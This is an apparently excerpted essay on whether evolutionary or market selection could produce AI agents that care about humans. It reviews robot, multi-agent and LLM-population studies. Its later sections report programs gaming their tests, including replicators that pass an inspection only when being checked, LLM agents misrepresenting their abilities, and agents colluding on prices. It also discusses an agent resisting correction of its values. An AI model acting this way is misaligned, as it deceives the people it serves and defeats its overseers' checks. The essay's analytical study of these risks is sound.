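Artificial agents inherit nothing from mammals, so experiments on them can help separate the effect of social pressure from that of the starting point. Researchers can also repeat the same evolutionary run many times, which nobody can do with human history. But they usually record only how agents behave and how many points an agent or its group earns. A high score can show that agents are prosocial within a game, but researchers can't tell from it whether the agents care about anyone or how they would treat someone outside the game.

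### Evolving a reward for other agents' apples

Wang and colleagues, in work first released in 2018, have come closest to testing the hopeful argument, because their outer-loop search could change the agents' internal rewards. They used two games in which five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps and earn a point for each apple they collect.

The games Cleanup and Harvest are both social dilemmas. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a separate body of water. Waste slows the apples' growth, and enough of it stops them growing. No apples are growing when the game starts, so someone has to leave the field and clean, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a bare patch stays bare. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but if they all do, the group ends up with fewer apples. Agents can also punish one another, giving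 up 1 point to take 50 from someone else.

Each agent learned from the sum of two rewards:

*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢᴱ + *u*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢᴱ is what agent *i* earns from the game, and *u*ᵢ is an added reward that depends on how the five players have been doing. A very small neural network calculates it:

*u*ᵢ = *v*₁ max(0, *w*₁·*f*ᵢ + *b*₁) + *v*₂ max(0, *w*₂·*f*ᵢ + *b*₂)

The list *f*ᵢ contains the recent earnings of all five players, starting with agent *i*'s own. In the version that worked best, an apple lost half its weight in this list after about 27 steps. The other symbols stand for fourteen numbers that the search could adjust. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both zero, the agent's reward comes only from its own apples. If the *v*s and *w*s are all positive, other players' apples also add to its reward.

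The researchers kept a population of 50 agents and drew five for each game. The agents learned how to act by playing, while a slower evolutionary process copied the more successful ones and slightly changed the numbers in their added rewards. New agents also inherited what their parents had learned, which doesn't happen in animals.

| Added reward | Choice of partners | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
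| None | Random | Total reward near 0 | Total reward near 400 |
| None | Similarly cooperative agents | No better | No better |
| Evolved separately for each agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Evolved separately for each agent | Similarly cooperative agents | Very high | Very high |
| One reward shared by all five and selected on the group's total | Random | Very high | Very high |

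Separately evolved rewards failed in Cleanup when partners were random, for the same reason that defectors beat cooperators in Nowak's model. If one agent finds other players' apples rewarding and spends half its time cleaning, the other four benefit from the cleaner water and have more time to pick apples. They therefore earn more than it does and leave more copies.

One solution was to group agents by how cooperative they had recently been. The measure in Cleanup was how long an agent had spent cleaning, and in Harvest it was how far its earnings fell below the average. Cooperators then mostly benefited other cooperators. The matching did nothing without an added reward that made agents respond to how others were doing.

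The other solution was to give all five players the same added reward function and keep the functions whose groups earned the most. Muir did something similar when he chose hens by the output of the whole cage. A shared reward function can't spread by making one player exploit the rest, because they all carry it. Selection on the agents' behaviour still depended on individual earnings. The shared reward did about as well as a hand-written dislike of inequality from an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

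These results support part of the hopeful argument. Nobody told the agents to value one another's success, and the search found a reward that made them act as if they did. But the search could only try added rewards based on the players' earnings, so one like this was easy to find. The agents also received exact information about everyone's earnings. Wang and colleagues mention replacing this with less reliable signals, like a smile or a frown, as a next step. Until someone does that, the experiment can't test Frank's claim that caring people do better because others can detect that they care.

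The two games also produced different social preferences. In Cleanup, one of the *v*s ended up close to zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that finding others' earnings rewarding was enough for agents. In Harvest, both *v*s were large, with opposite signs. The researchers suggest that agents there had to guard against others picking too much.

A made-up example shows how opposite signs could do this. Let *S* be the players' recent apples, and let the added reward be *u* = max(0, *S*) − 2 max(0, *S* − 10). Then *u* is 6 when *S* is 6, 0 when *S* is 20, and −10 when *S* is 30. An agent with this reward would gain when the players eat moderately and lose when they eat too much.

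This gives the outcome-space argument some support. Selection for the group's total produced two sets of preferences in agents of the same design, even though it could vary only fourteen numbers, so a larger change in the environment might well produce larger differences. However, both successful rewards took other players into account, and only some of the differences between them would matter to someone who wanted a benign agent.

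Nobody measured whether these agents would spare a creature that wasn't playing. Their added reward gave them no reason to, because before the search began, the designers had limited *f*ᵢ to entries for the five players.

### Robots that share food

Evolution can also shape behaviour directly, without a reward function or any learning. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that pushed food to a white wall. Each robot's genes set the 33 connections in its neural network. When a robot delivered an item, one output of its network determined whether it kept a reward of *c* or gave it up so that the other seven could split a reward of *b*.

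The researchers varied relatedness by filling groups with different proportions of clones. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of *c* to *b* and evolved twenty populations under each combination for 500 generations. Robots came to share most of their food when relatedness was greater than *c*/*b* and very little when it was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the two were equal, the robots still shared about half their food on average, as they had at the start, but the populations came to differ from one another in how much they shared.

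Few results about selection and altruism are as repeatable as this one. Hamilton's rule held even though many single mutations had large effects, while his original theory assumes small ones. The robots had no memory and couldn't recognise relatives, and their networks didn't track how other robots were doing. Waibel and colleagues therefore showed that selection can reliably produce altruistic behaviour in agents that almost certainly feel nothing for one another.

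*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which a robot could push a small token alone and earn 1 point for itself, or help push a large one, which took at least two robots and earned a point for each of the group's ten members. Two robots could therefore earn the group 2 points by each pushing a small token, or 10 by pushing a large one together. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related ones cooperated on the large ones at their own expense. When there were only large tokens, the robots evolved to push them together. Tomasello's account of human foragers similarly begins with food that nobody could get alone.

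### Robots that mislead

Genetically related robots can also evolve to share information. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated colonies of ten robots searching for food. Both the food and a poison gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close. Robots could switch on a blue light that others could see.

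When the robots in a colony were genetically identical and selection acted on whole colonies, two signalling systems evolved. In 12 of 20 runs, robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they also avoided blue light. The first system had a higher average score, 260 against 197. Yet no run switched systems in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed its signals or its response would have disrupted communication in its colony.

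This is clearer evidence for the outcome-space argument than the apple games, because the pressure was the same in every run. It also shows why the number of endpoints can be misleading, since how reliable selection looks depends on which details matter. A designer who needed robots to signal at the food would have succeeded about 60% of the time, whereas one who only needed them to signal usefully would have succeeded nearly every time.

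The result was very different when the robots were unrelated and selection acted on individuals. Only eight of the ten robots could fit at the food, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place. In all 20 runs, robots tended to light up when they were far from the food, although in 17 of them robots were still attracted to blue light. These colonies did worse than colonies whose lights didn't work.

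Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed this process more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. In the first generations, robots flashed a blue light at random. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so the light was brightest there and gave the location away. After about sixteen generations the light began to carry less information, because robots that stayed dark near the food did better. By the last ten of 500 generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near food, though 11.2% still lit up there more than half the time. Concealment never became complete, because robots lost less by lighting up once others responded less to the light.

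The researchers rewarded agents only for time spent near food and away from poison. Withholding information evolved as a side effect of competition. On the hopeful view, human kindness was also a side effect, in its case of the need for allies.

### Why reciprocity didn't evolve

Human cooperation extends well beyond relatives, so the more important test is whether unrelated agents evolve to help each other. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, gave robots good conditions for reciprocity to evolve. Two robots foraged together for a whole trial. Sometimes one got stuck, and it got free five times faster if its partner came and stayed beside it. Each robot had an input that recorded how often its partner had helped.

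In ten runs of 2,000 generations, unrelated robots became good at finding food but hardly ever helped each other. They were capable of reciprocity, since robots evolved to return help when the researchers rewarded them directly for doing so. When the researchers added about one of these reciprocating robots per generation to new populations, reciprocity persisted in all fifteen runs.

Reciprocity was difficult to evolve. The reciprocating robots bred in the experiment differed from a selfish one by at least 15 mutations, and by 25 on average. Robots partway between the two did badly. Some attended so closely to their partners that they neglected to eat, and others ran into a stuck partner and couldn't get away. Reciprocity is an advantage only if enough others already reciprocate, so selection did not preserve and improve these first attempts. Starting with robots that always helped made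 no difference, because helping disappeared before it could become conditional.

Nowak's formula gives the conditions under which reciprocity can survive, but it doesn't predict whether mutation will ever produce a reciprocator. These robots could have kept reciprocity once it appeared but were very unlikely to acquire it, like the bacteria that took 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to use citrate. André and Nolfi suggest that reciprocity evolves more easily where some cooperation already benefits the cooperator, and does so more when others join in.

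The experiment is encouraging for designers in one respect, since direct selection succeeded within 1,500 generations where ordinary competition had failed. It succeeded because the researchers could count how often a robot freed its partner, but nobody has a comparable way to measure concern for others.

### High scores by unintended routes

Even when researchers choose what to measure, an outer-loop search may raise the score in ways they didn't want. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of such surprises from people who run these searches. In one, from the experiments with blue lights, some robots in competing groups still lit up when they found food, but drove behind the food, where the others couldn't see them.

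In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and stiff, and gained speed by falling over. In another project, a search for repairs to a faulty sorting program produced one that always returned an empty list, which the test counted as correctly sorted. A third search scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring system then gave perfect marks to it and to other programs.

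A score for kindness could go wrong in the same way. A search that favoured agents whose companions showed little distress would favour agents that merely stopped their companions from showing distress as much as agents that comforted them.

Charles Ofria's experiment is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to breed kind agents by weeding out the rest. He wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system tested it in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Because the test always used the same inputs, some programs had evolved to pass it by not copying themselves when they received those inputs.

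Ofria then made the test inputs look like those in the normal environment. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could copy itself faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population. These programs were far too simple to understand that anyone was testing them. Selection kept whatever passed, so someone breeding agents for kindness could end up with convincing imitators even if no agent planned to deceive anyone.

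In another experiment, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. A well-known design steers smoothly towards it, but many of their robots spun their way there instead. The researchers found that a huge range of genetic settings produced spinning, while the smooth design required a delicate balance, so the search was much more likely to find spinning. Spinning also worked better at high speed. Nobody knows whether kindness in machines would arise from a wide range of settings, as spinning did, or require a delicate balance.

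Lehman and colleagues chose striking cases from 90 submissions, so their collection can't show how often searches go wrong. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended. Researchers fixed most of these problems once they noticed them. It was easy to notice a creature falling over instead of walking, but an agent's lack of concern for others might stay hidden for as long as helping them benefited the agent.

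### Learning agents and unfamiliar partners

Agents can also learn to cooperate or compete without evolution. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents on two games. In Gathering, the agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other player from the game. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more when apples were scarce. In Wolfpack, two hunters chased prey and earned more if they were close together when one caught it, so they learned to hunt as a team.

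Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Greater ability helped the agents learn whichever behaviour the game rewarded, rather than pushing them towards kindness or cruelty.

Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021 with more than 80 test scenarios, tests whether such behaviour carries over to strangers. Researchers train a group of agents together on a game, then put some of them into the same game with unfamiliar agents, sometimes as the majority and sometimes one at a time. The tests revealed weaknesses that didn't show in the agents' training scores, which fits the view of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues that methods for producing cooperation tend to be brittle.

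This matters because humans would be unfamiliar partners for any agent that had learned to cooperate only with other agents. However, Melting Pot scores the agents under test by their own rewards. An agent that took advantage of trusting strangers could score very well, so a high score is a sign of social skill but not necessarily of goodwill.

### Populations of language models

Robots can pass on behaviour by sharing what they have learned as well as by copying genes. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* reports that robots may give up some of their own chance of survival to help those they share information with. Language models make this kind of cultural evolution much easier to study, because an agent's strategy can be a sentence that another agent reads and adapts. The models also start from human writing instead of random connections, so they already have a lot of knowledge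 about cooperation. Experiments with them can therefore show whether selection strengthens or removes existing cooperative tendencies, but not how it would create those tendencies from nothing.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a game of indirect reciprocity. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, half of them could give some of their units to a partner, who received double the amount. No agent met the same partner twice, but donors saw how generous the recipient had been in the previous round. After the twelve rounds, the better-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors'. If everyone always gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units.

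Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined in all five with GPT-4o, and sometimes grew before collapsing with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The suggested first gift fell from 20% in a first-generation GPT-4o strategy to 6% in one from the tenth generation. Between two Claude strategies from the same generations, it rose from 40% to 62%, and the later strategy had elaborate rules for giving less to ungenerous agents.

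Small differences in initial generosity may have mattered too. Agents gave away 50 to 54% in the first generation of the three successful Claude runs, and 44 and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs enough initial generosity to avoid ending in mutual defection. With only five runs, the true success rate for this model could be from 15% to 95%.

When agents could also spend units to take units away from others, Claude's scores rose but Gemini's fell sharply, because Gemini agents punished their partners in 14% of encounters and Claude agents in fewer than 0.1%. As in human societies, punishment supported cooperation only when agents used it well.

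Selection may not have caused all of these changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make strategies kinder when it rewrites them, generosity will grow even if the survivors are chosen at random. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) makes a similar point about agents that propose rules in words and vote on them. Whether such a group adopts rules that benefit everyone depends partly on the underlying model's biases and how researchers prompt it.

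Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, separated the two effects by including populations without selection. Their agents did arithmetic and did not interact. All twenty agents in a population ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each earned 100 units for any answer. In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer, so they had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. In the other, they lost one unit for every token (a short piece of text), with no penalty for mistakes. When an agent went bankrupt, the model replaced it by rewording the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. In a third condition, the researchers replaced agents at random.

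| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy seemed to rise even without selection, by about half as much as it did when mistakes led to fines. With ten runs per condition, that rise could be due to chance. But it shows how easily researchers could credit selection with a change that came from the model's rewriting habits.

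The collapse to 10% matters more for the question of kindness, because the second market didn't reward wrong answers. Agents that wrote less survived longer, and such agents make more mistakes. They couldn't have planned this, since they had no memory and never learned the rules or their results. Selection for cheap agents could also unintentionally reduce considerate behaviour if it takes extra time or text, though selection could increase that behaviour if it goes together with something buyers want.

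Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, returned to social dilemmas with newer models and much larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write either collective or selfish strategies for three games and then turn each strategy into a program, which produced 9,216 programs. They then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of another user whose program had earned more. In the larger groups, selfish programs took over and everyone ended up earning little.

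One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player either keeps 1 unit or contributes it, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally. Everyone gets 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. In a group of *n*, a player gets back only 2/*n* of a unit from her own contribution. She therefore loses 0.5 units by contributing in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64, so the incentive to keep the unit nearly doubles.

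The players were anonymous and knew only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. They couldn't build a reputation or choose their partners, and the hopeful argument relies on both conditions. The result is therefore a warning about markets that lack these conditions, but it doesn't refute the argument. Selection also acted on users' instructions. The models could still write cooperative strategies when asked, so the experiment doesn't show that the models had become more selfish.

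Partner choice doesn't guarantee honesty either. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Zonghao Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Partner choice seems to have rewarded agents for looking capable, presumably because clients couldn't check their abilities.

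In 2025 Batu El and James Zou reported a similar effect when they trained models on the choices of simulated audiences. In one test, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Both experiments measured what agents told others, so they can't show whether the agents had any lasting wish to deceive.

Successful cooperation between agents can also harm people. In another 2026 study that Pilgrim and colleagues cite, Yingtao Tian found that two agents selling in the same market could coordinate their prices with guidance from a third model. The sellers benefited each other at their customers' expense. Vallinder and Hughes had already worried about this kind of collusion but left open how to produce agents that cooperate when it is good for society and refuse when it is against human interests.

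## Whom evolved kindness covers, and whether it lasts

Even if selection produced intrinsic concern for others, humans could rely on it only if it extended to them and lasted once the agents needed nothing from them. Agents that cared about one another could still cooperate at humans' expense, as sellers who fix prices cooperate at their customers' expense.

### Altruism and hostility evolving together

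Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated how war could favour both altruism within groups and hostility between them. Their model had 20 groups of 26 people, and each person inherited two traits, which could occur in any combination.

| | Tolerant | Parochial |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Contributes to the group and exchanges benefits with outsiders | Contributes to the group and fights outsiders |
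| Non-altruist | Contributes nothing but exchanges benefits with outsiders | Contributes nothing and is hostile to outsiders, but won't risk death fighting them |

Altruists and parochial people were both at a disadvantage within their group. An altruist gave up 0.01 to produce 0.02, but all 26 members shared the 0.02, so she got back less than 0.001. When two groups met peacefully, a tolerant person gained 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, and a parochial person gained nothing.

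War could outweigh these losses. The chance that a meeting turned hostile was one minus the product of the shares of tolerant people in the two groups. If 90% of each group was tolerant, the chance was 19%, and if half of each group was, it was 75%. The probability that a hostile meeting led to war equaled the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. War killed 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the side with more parochial altruists won, it also killed a share of the remaining losers equal to 2.5 times its lead. A winner with a lead of 20 percentage points therefore killed half of the remaining losers, and the winners' children took the empty places.

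The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, most people were tolerant non-altruists, 4% were parochial altruists, and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. War then killed 3.6% of the population each generation, less than a third of what archaeology and studies of small-scale societies suggest for early humans. The population could switch between the states in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

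Neither altruism nor parochialism could have spread alone. Parochial altruists did well together because wars were mostly between groups with many of them and groups with few, so the gains from victory went largely to other parochial altruists.

Tolerant altruists, who help their own group and get on with others, were rare in both of the model's states, which is worrying for anyone who wants benign agents. But the model leaves out reputation and partner choice, which might favour them. Larger groups and more migration made parochial altruists less common. Choi and Bowles stress that nobody has found genes for these traits, and that teaching can redirect or override human parochialism.

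Real people favour insiders almost everywhere. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021), 18,411 people could give units to partners, who received double the amount given. People gave more to compatriots than to foreigners or people of unknown nationality, and the difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it was much the same in private as in public, so reputation can't fully explain it. It seemed to come more from favouring compatriots than from ill will towards foreigners, although people in the game could harm others only by withholding help.

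The evidence for hostility toward outsiders is weaker. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) let football fans and party supporters choose between helping their own side harmlessly and helping it by hurting the other. Most were reluctant to do harm, except in a conflict where the groups differed over morality. Competition can even be harsher among insiders. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) let people in 51 countries spend money to seize an opponent's money or to defend their own. Participants spent more against compatriots than against foreigners.

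*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) tested the model more directly by measuring altruism and parochialism separately. Among rival German football fans and American party supporters, both traits helped to predict who would harm the other side, as the model assumes. The model's predictions about the effects of conflict were less accurate. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who have deadly conflicts with neighbouring peoples, those living near the border were more altruistic than those in the interior, but no more parochial. Americans were more parochial towards groups with which they saw more conflict, but no more altruistic towards their own. The same person can therefore be parochial towards one group and tolerant of another, which the model doesn't allow. Böhm and colleagues report that most scholars now find the genetic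 version of the model implausible, though a version in which culture changes people's preferences may still be right.

So kindness to insiders probably doesn't require hostility to outsiders. But designers who selected whole groups of agents, and let groups gain by harming one another, would recreate the conditions under which the two evolve together.

### Insiders, outsiders or objects

How evolved agents would treat humans would depend on whether they saw them as insiders, outsiders or objects, the three categories Byrnes describes. Insiders could expect help, but also punishment if the agents thought they had cheated. Outsiders might do well in peace but badly in a conflict. Objects would get neither kindness nor spite, and the agents might clear them away as people clear a forest to build a road.

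Whether evolved agents would care about humans is hard to predict because selection makes social recognition only as accurate as a species needs, as it did in herring gulls. If the agents evolved in a world without humans, selection would neither favour nor penalise concern for humans, so whether they had it would be an accident of how they recognised one another.

Byrnes doubts that human concern depends on similarity, a rule that would leave humans badly off if artificial agents followed it. A dog can befriend a goat, which looks, sounds and smells quite different, and he thinks people like elephants for their faces and the way they move. The face detector in the human brainstem seems to respond to little more than three dark blobs in an inverted triangle. If he is right, whether agents become fond of humans might depend on some equally superficial feature.

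A designer who wrote the reward function by hand could choose what set off these reactions. Byrnes thinks it would be easy to build a machine that found cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting. The designer would also have to avoid making the machine's concern too broad, since a machine that felt compassion for microbes or teddy bears might sacrifice people for them.

*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* argues that people rank humans above animals mainly because of species membership. People gave humans more protection even when the animals had greater mental abilities. Artificial agents with the same tendency would put other artificial agents ahead of humans, even if they knew that humans were intelligent and could suffer.

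### When the other party is no longer useful or dangerous

In 1751 the philosopher David Hume imagined creatures that lived among humans but were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought compassion should lead us to treat them gently, but that they would have no claim to justice. He thought animals were plainly in this position. He added that imagining American Indians to be in the same position had made Europeans "throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

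Most of the pressures behind human cooperation depend on what the other party can do. Reciprocity requires someone who can return a favour, reputation requires someone whose opinion matters, and partner choice requires someone who can refuse to cooperate. Foragers who depend on each other for food have a stake in each other's welfare, but an AI that could do everything for itself would have no such stake in humans. Any kindness it still showed them would have to come from motives that no longer benefited it.

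Such motives can fail badly. In 1835 about 900 Māori sailed to the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, where some 1,700 Moriori lived. The Moriori had long renounced killing and decided not to fight. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest, and by the early 1860s only about a hundred Moriori were left. Nothing suggests that the invaders had less capacity for kindness than other people. Being close to the victims doesn't reliably prevent killing either. Buchanan and Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, point out that killers in the Rwandan genocide mostly used machetes, often on their own neighbours.

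People also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and many of these animals live in conditions that few people would accept for a pet. Hardly anyone hates these animals, but people want the food and the animals can't refuse to provide it.

People still show some kindness towards the powerless. In the dictator game, one person decides how to split some money with a stranger who has no say. Christoph Engel reviewed more than a hundred studies of the game in 2011 and found that people gave away 28% on average, while about a third gave nothing. The sums were usually small, so the game can't show how many people would give up something they badly wanted.

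Children seem less inclined than adults to prioritize humans over animals. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks et al., 2021) asked people whom they would save in imaginary emergencies. Many children aged five to nine valued a dog's life as much as a person's, and most would save ten pigs over one human. Nearly all adults would save one human over a hundred dogs or pigs.

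This narrowing may be related to what people eat. *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals from childhood to adulthood* (Bagus, Thiede and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 571 Germans aged 8 to 74. Among children, meat-eaters and vegetarians judged meat similarly. Older meat-eaters were more accepting of meat, with the steepest rise at around 14, and were more likely to say that animals matter less than humans. Older vegetarians hardly differed from younger ones. People may change their moral views to fit what they already do. But the study compared different people at each age, so the pattern could also arise because those who care most about animals stop eating meat. If benefiting from a harm does make people care less about its victims, an agent that gained by harming humans might change in the same way.

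### How moral concern widened

Over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, banned some forms of cruelty to animals, recognised human rights and spent large sums on people with severe disabilities. Many of those who benefited could offer little in return and posed no threat. This is the best evidence that evolved beings can come to care about the powerless.

Buchanan and Powell call this widening the "inclusivist anomaly" because they think natural selection can't explain it. Early humans who refused to exploit animals would have lost food and labour, and groups that gave outsiders the same rights as members would have been vulnerable to groups that didn't. Wide concern also wasn't an automatic side effect of other evolved abilities, since people had empathy, reasoning and moral rules for tens of thousands of years before many of them believed in anything like universal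 rights.

Darwin suggested that reason widened people's sympathies. As tribes joined into nations, the "simplest reason" would lead people to sympathize with fellow citizens they had never met, and after that only an artificial barrier kept them from sympathizing with everyone. Buchanan and Powell reply that this explains how sympathy could widen, but not why it widened in only some societies.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gives self-interest a larger role. He argues that great inequality can't last now that the poor and oppressed have better means of violent retaliation. Buchanan and Powell object that animals can't retaliate, and that exploited people often can't do enough damage to change their exploiters' behaviour. If people's concern for others widened mostly because those they had excluded became dangerous, that gives no reason to expect a powerful AI to show mercy to humans who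 can't threaten it.

Yudkowsky and Soares credit Christianity with part of the end of slavery. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they add that people have had little chance to learn whether a society can keep believing in universal equality for a century or two without a religion that teaches it. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries and found that how far altruism extended varied with a society's economic, political and religious organisation. They think economic incentives and democracy may partly explain the variation, although surveys like these can't establish the cause.

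Wide concern may also depend on living conditions. Buchanan and Powell call it a "luxury good", likely to be widespread and stable only when life is fairly safe and prosperous. It can erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, replies that this concedes too much to those who think human nature sets narrow limits on concern, because it implies that the poor and violent places that most need tolerance are the least able to sustain it. He would rely on institutions that get people to cooperate even when their sympathies are narrow. That is sensible for human societies, but institutions need some way to enforce compliance, and they might have none that works on an AI more powerful than they are.

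Attitudes to slavery changed within a few generations. This is good evidence that culture caused most of the change, because genetic evolution could have done little in that time. But argument alone would probably not have moved people who felt nothing for others, so the evolved feelings were necessary too. An outer-loop search that reproduced only the selection pressures on early humans would therefore leave out much of what widened human concern.

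### Exploiters in a population of cooperators

A population may not stay free of exploiters even if almost everyone in it is kind. A trait is under frequency-dependent selection when its success depends on how common it is. Frank's lasting mixture of honest people and opportunists is an example, because opportunists do best when they are rare.

Suppose that a partnership is worth 4 to an honest person, 5 to an undetected exploiter and nothing to a detected one. People are warier when exploiters are common, so let the chance of detecting an exploiter be ten times the exploiters' share of the population, and ignore the small losses to their victims.

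| Exploiters in the population | Chance of seeing through one | Average for an exploiter | Average for an honest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 4.5 | 4 |
| 2% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5 | 4 |

Exploiters do better than honest people when they make up less than 2% of the population and worse when they make up more, so their share rises or falls until it settles at 2%. It settles there even though everyone would easily recognise exploiters if there were many of them.

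In 1995 the psychologist Linda Mealey proposed that selection maintains human psychopathy in this way. Alternatively, harmful mutations may keep appearing as fast as selection removes them, or psychopaths may be the extreme end of ordinary variation in empathy and fearfulness. In 2021 Lesleigh Pullman and colleagues combined studies of handedness to look for signs of disturbed brain development, and found no clear overall link between psychopathy and being left-handed or ambidextrous. That counts somewhat against the idea that psychopathy is a disorder, but the evidence is indirect and the question remains open.

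Whichever explanation is right, psychopathy survived a very long period in which people lived among good judges of character. A search that worked as well as human evolution might therefore still leave a few dangerous agents in each population, and a developer would have to avoid choosing one of them. Exploitative software would also face weaker limits than human exploiters do. A human psychopath needs other people's cooperation and can't copy himself, but an exploitative agent might not need willing partners, and a developer who unknowingly picked one might copy it a million times.

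### Whether kindness survives reflection

An agent that cared about humans might later examine its own motives and change them. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that this reflection would probably destroy any kindness the agent had acquired. He expects an AI's goals to be a jumble of things that happened to correlate with success in training. The AI would have to resolve the conflicts it noticed among these goals, and he thinks the result would depend heavily on how it did so.

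In one of his examples, an AI is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends harsh strategies when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. It might decide that the theory is right and replace its kindness with other tools that win allies just as well. Another AI might notice that it is nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. People sometimes notice, similarly, that they would rush to save a drowning child in front of them but do little for children far away, and they may conclude that they should care more about the distant children. The AI could become just as consistent by no longer caring about the human it can see.

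Soares also describes someone who enjoys sneering at opponents but has a slight doubt about it. After enough reflection, that person may act on the doubt, even though the pleasure was much stronger. Other people read a few philosophy books and become committed nihilists. He admits that each of his AI examples is individually implausible, but he claims that, in general, small differences in how an agent reflects can lead to large differences in what it does.

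These examples are better evidence that reflection is unpredictable than that it destroys kindness. The person who stops sneering becomes kinder, and Darwin thought reflection had helped sympathy to spread. People who care about animals and also eat them face a conflict much like that of the AI with the camera. Some give up meat, and others decide that animals matter less.

The main reply to Soares is that an agent judges any change to its values by the values it has now. A mother who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her happy but indifferent to them, because she cares what would happen to them afterwards. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in 2008. Let *U* be the score an agent now gives each possible outcome. Given the same options, a future self that still chooses by *U* will pick an outcome that scores at least as high on *U* as the one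 a future self with different values would pick. The agent therefore has a reason to keep *U*, unless keeping it uses too many resources or someone rewards the agent for changing. If *U* includes human welfare, tools that merely win allies are no substitute for kindness, because they would not make the agent look after humans it didn't need.

This is a strong reply for an agent with a single, settled set of values, but Soares is worried about agents that don't have one. Kindness that is active only when an agent sees a face may have no influence while the agent redesigns itself. An agent that cared about being kind, as well as about the people in front of it, would be better protected against losing its kindness. Byrnes's approval reward might produce this concern in humans, who take pride in their own compassion. Even then, values could change through small steps that the agent never recognised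 as a threat. For example, the mother who would refuse the pill might take a job that left her less and less time for her children.

An agent that wanted to protect its values would also protect any limits on whom it cared about. If it cared only about other AIs, it would have little reason to let anyone extend its concern to humans. Developers would therefore need to get the scope of its concern right before it could resist correction.

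## Whether AI development resembles natural selection

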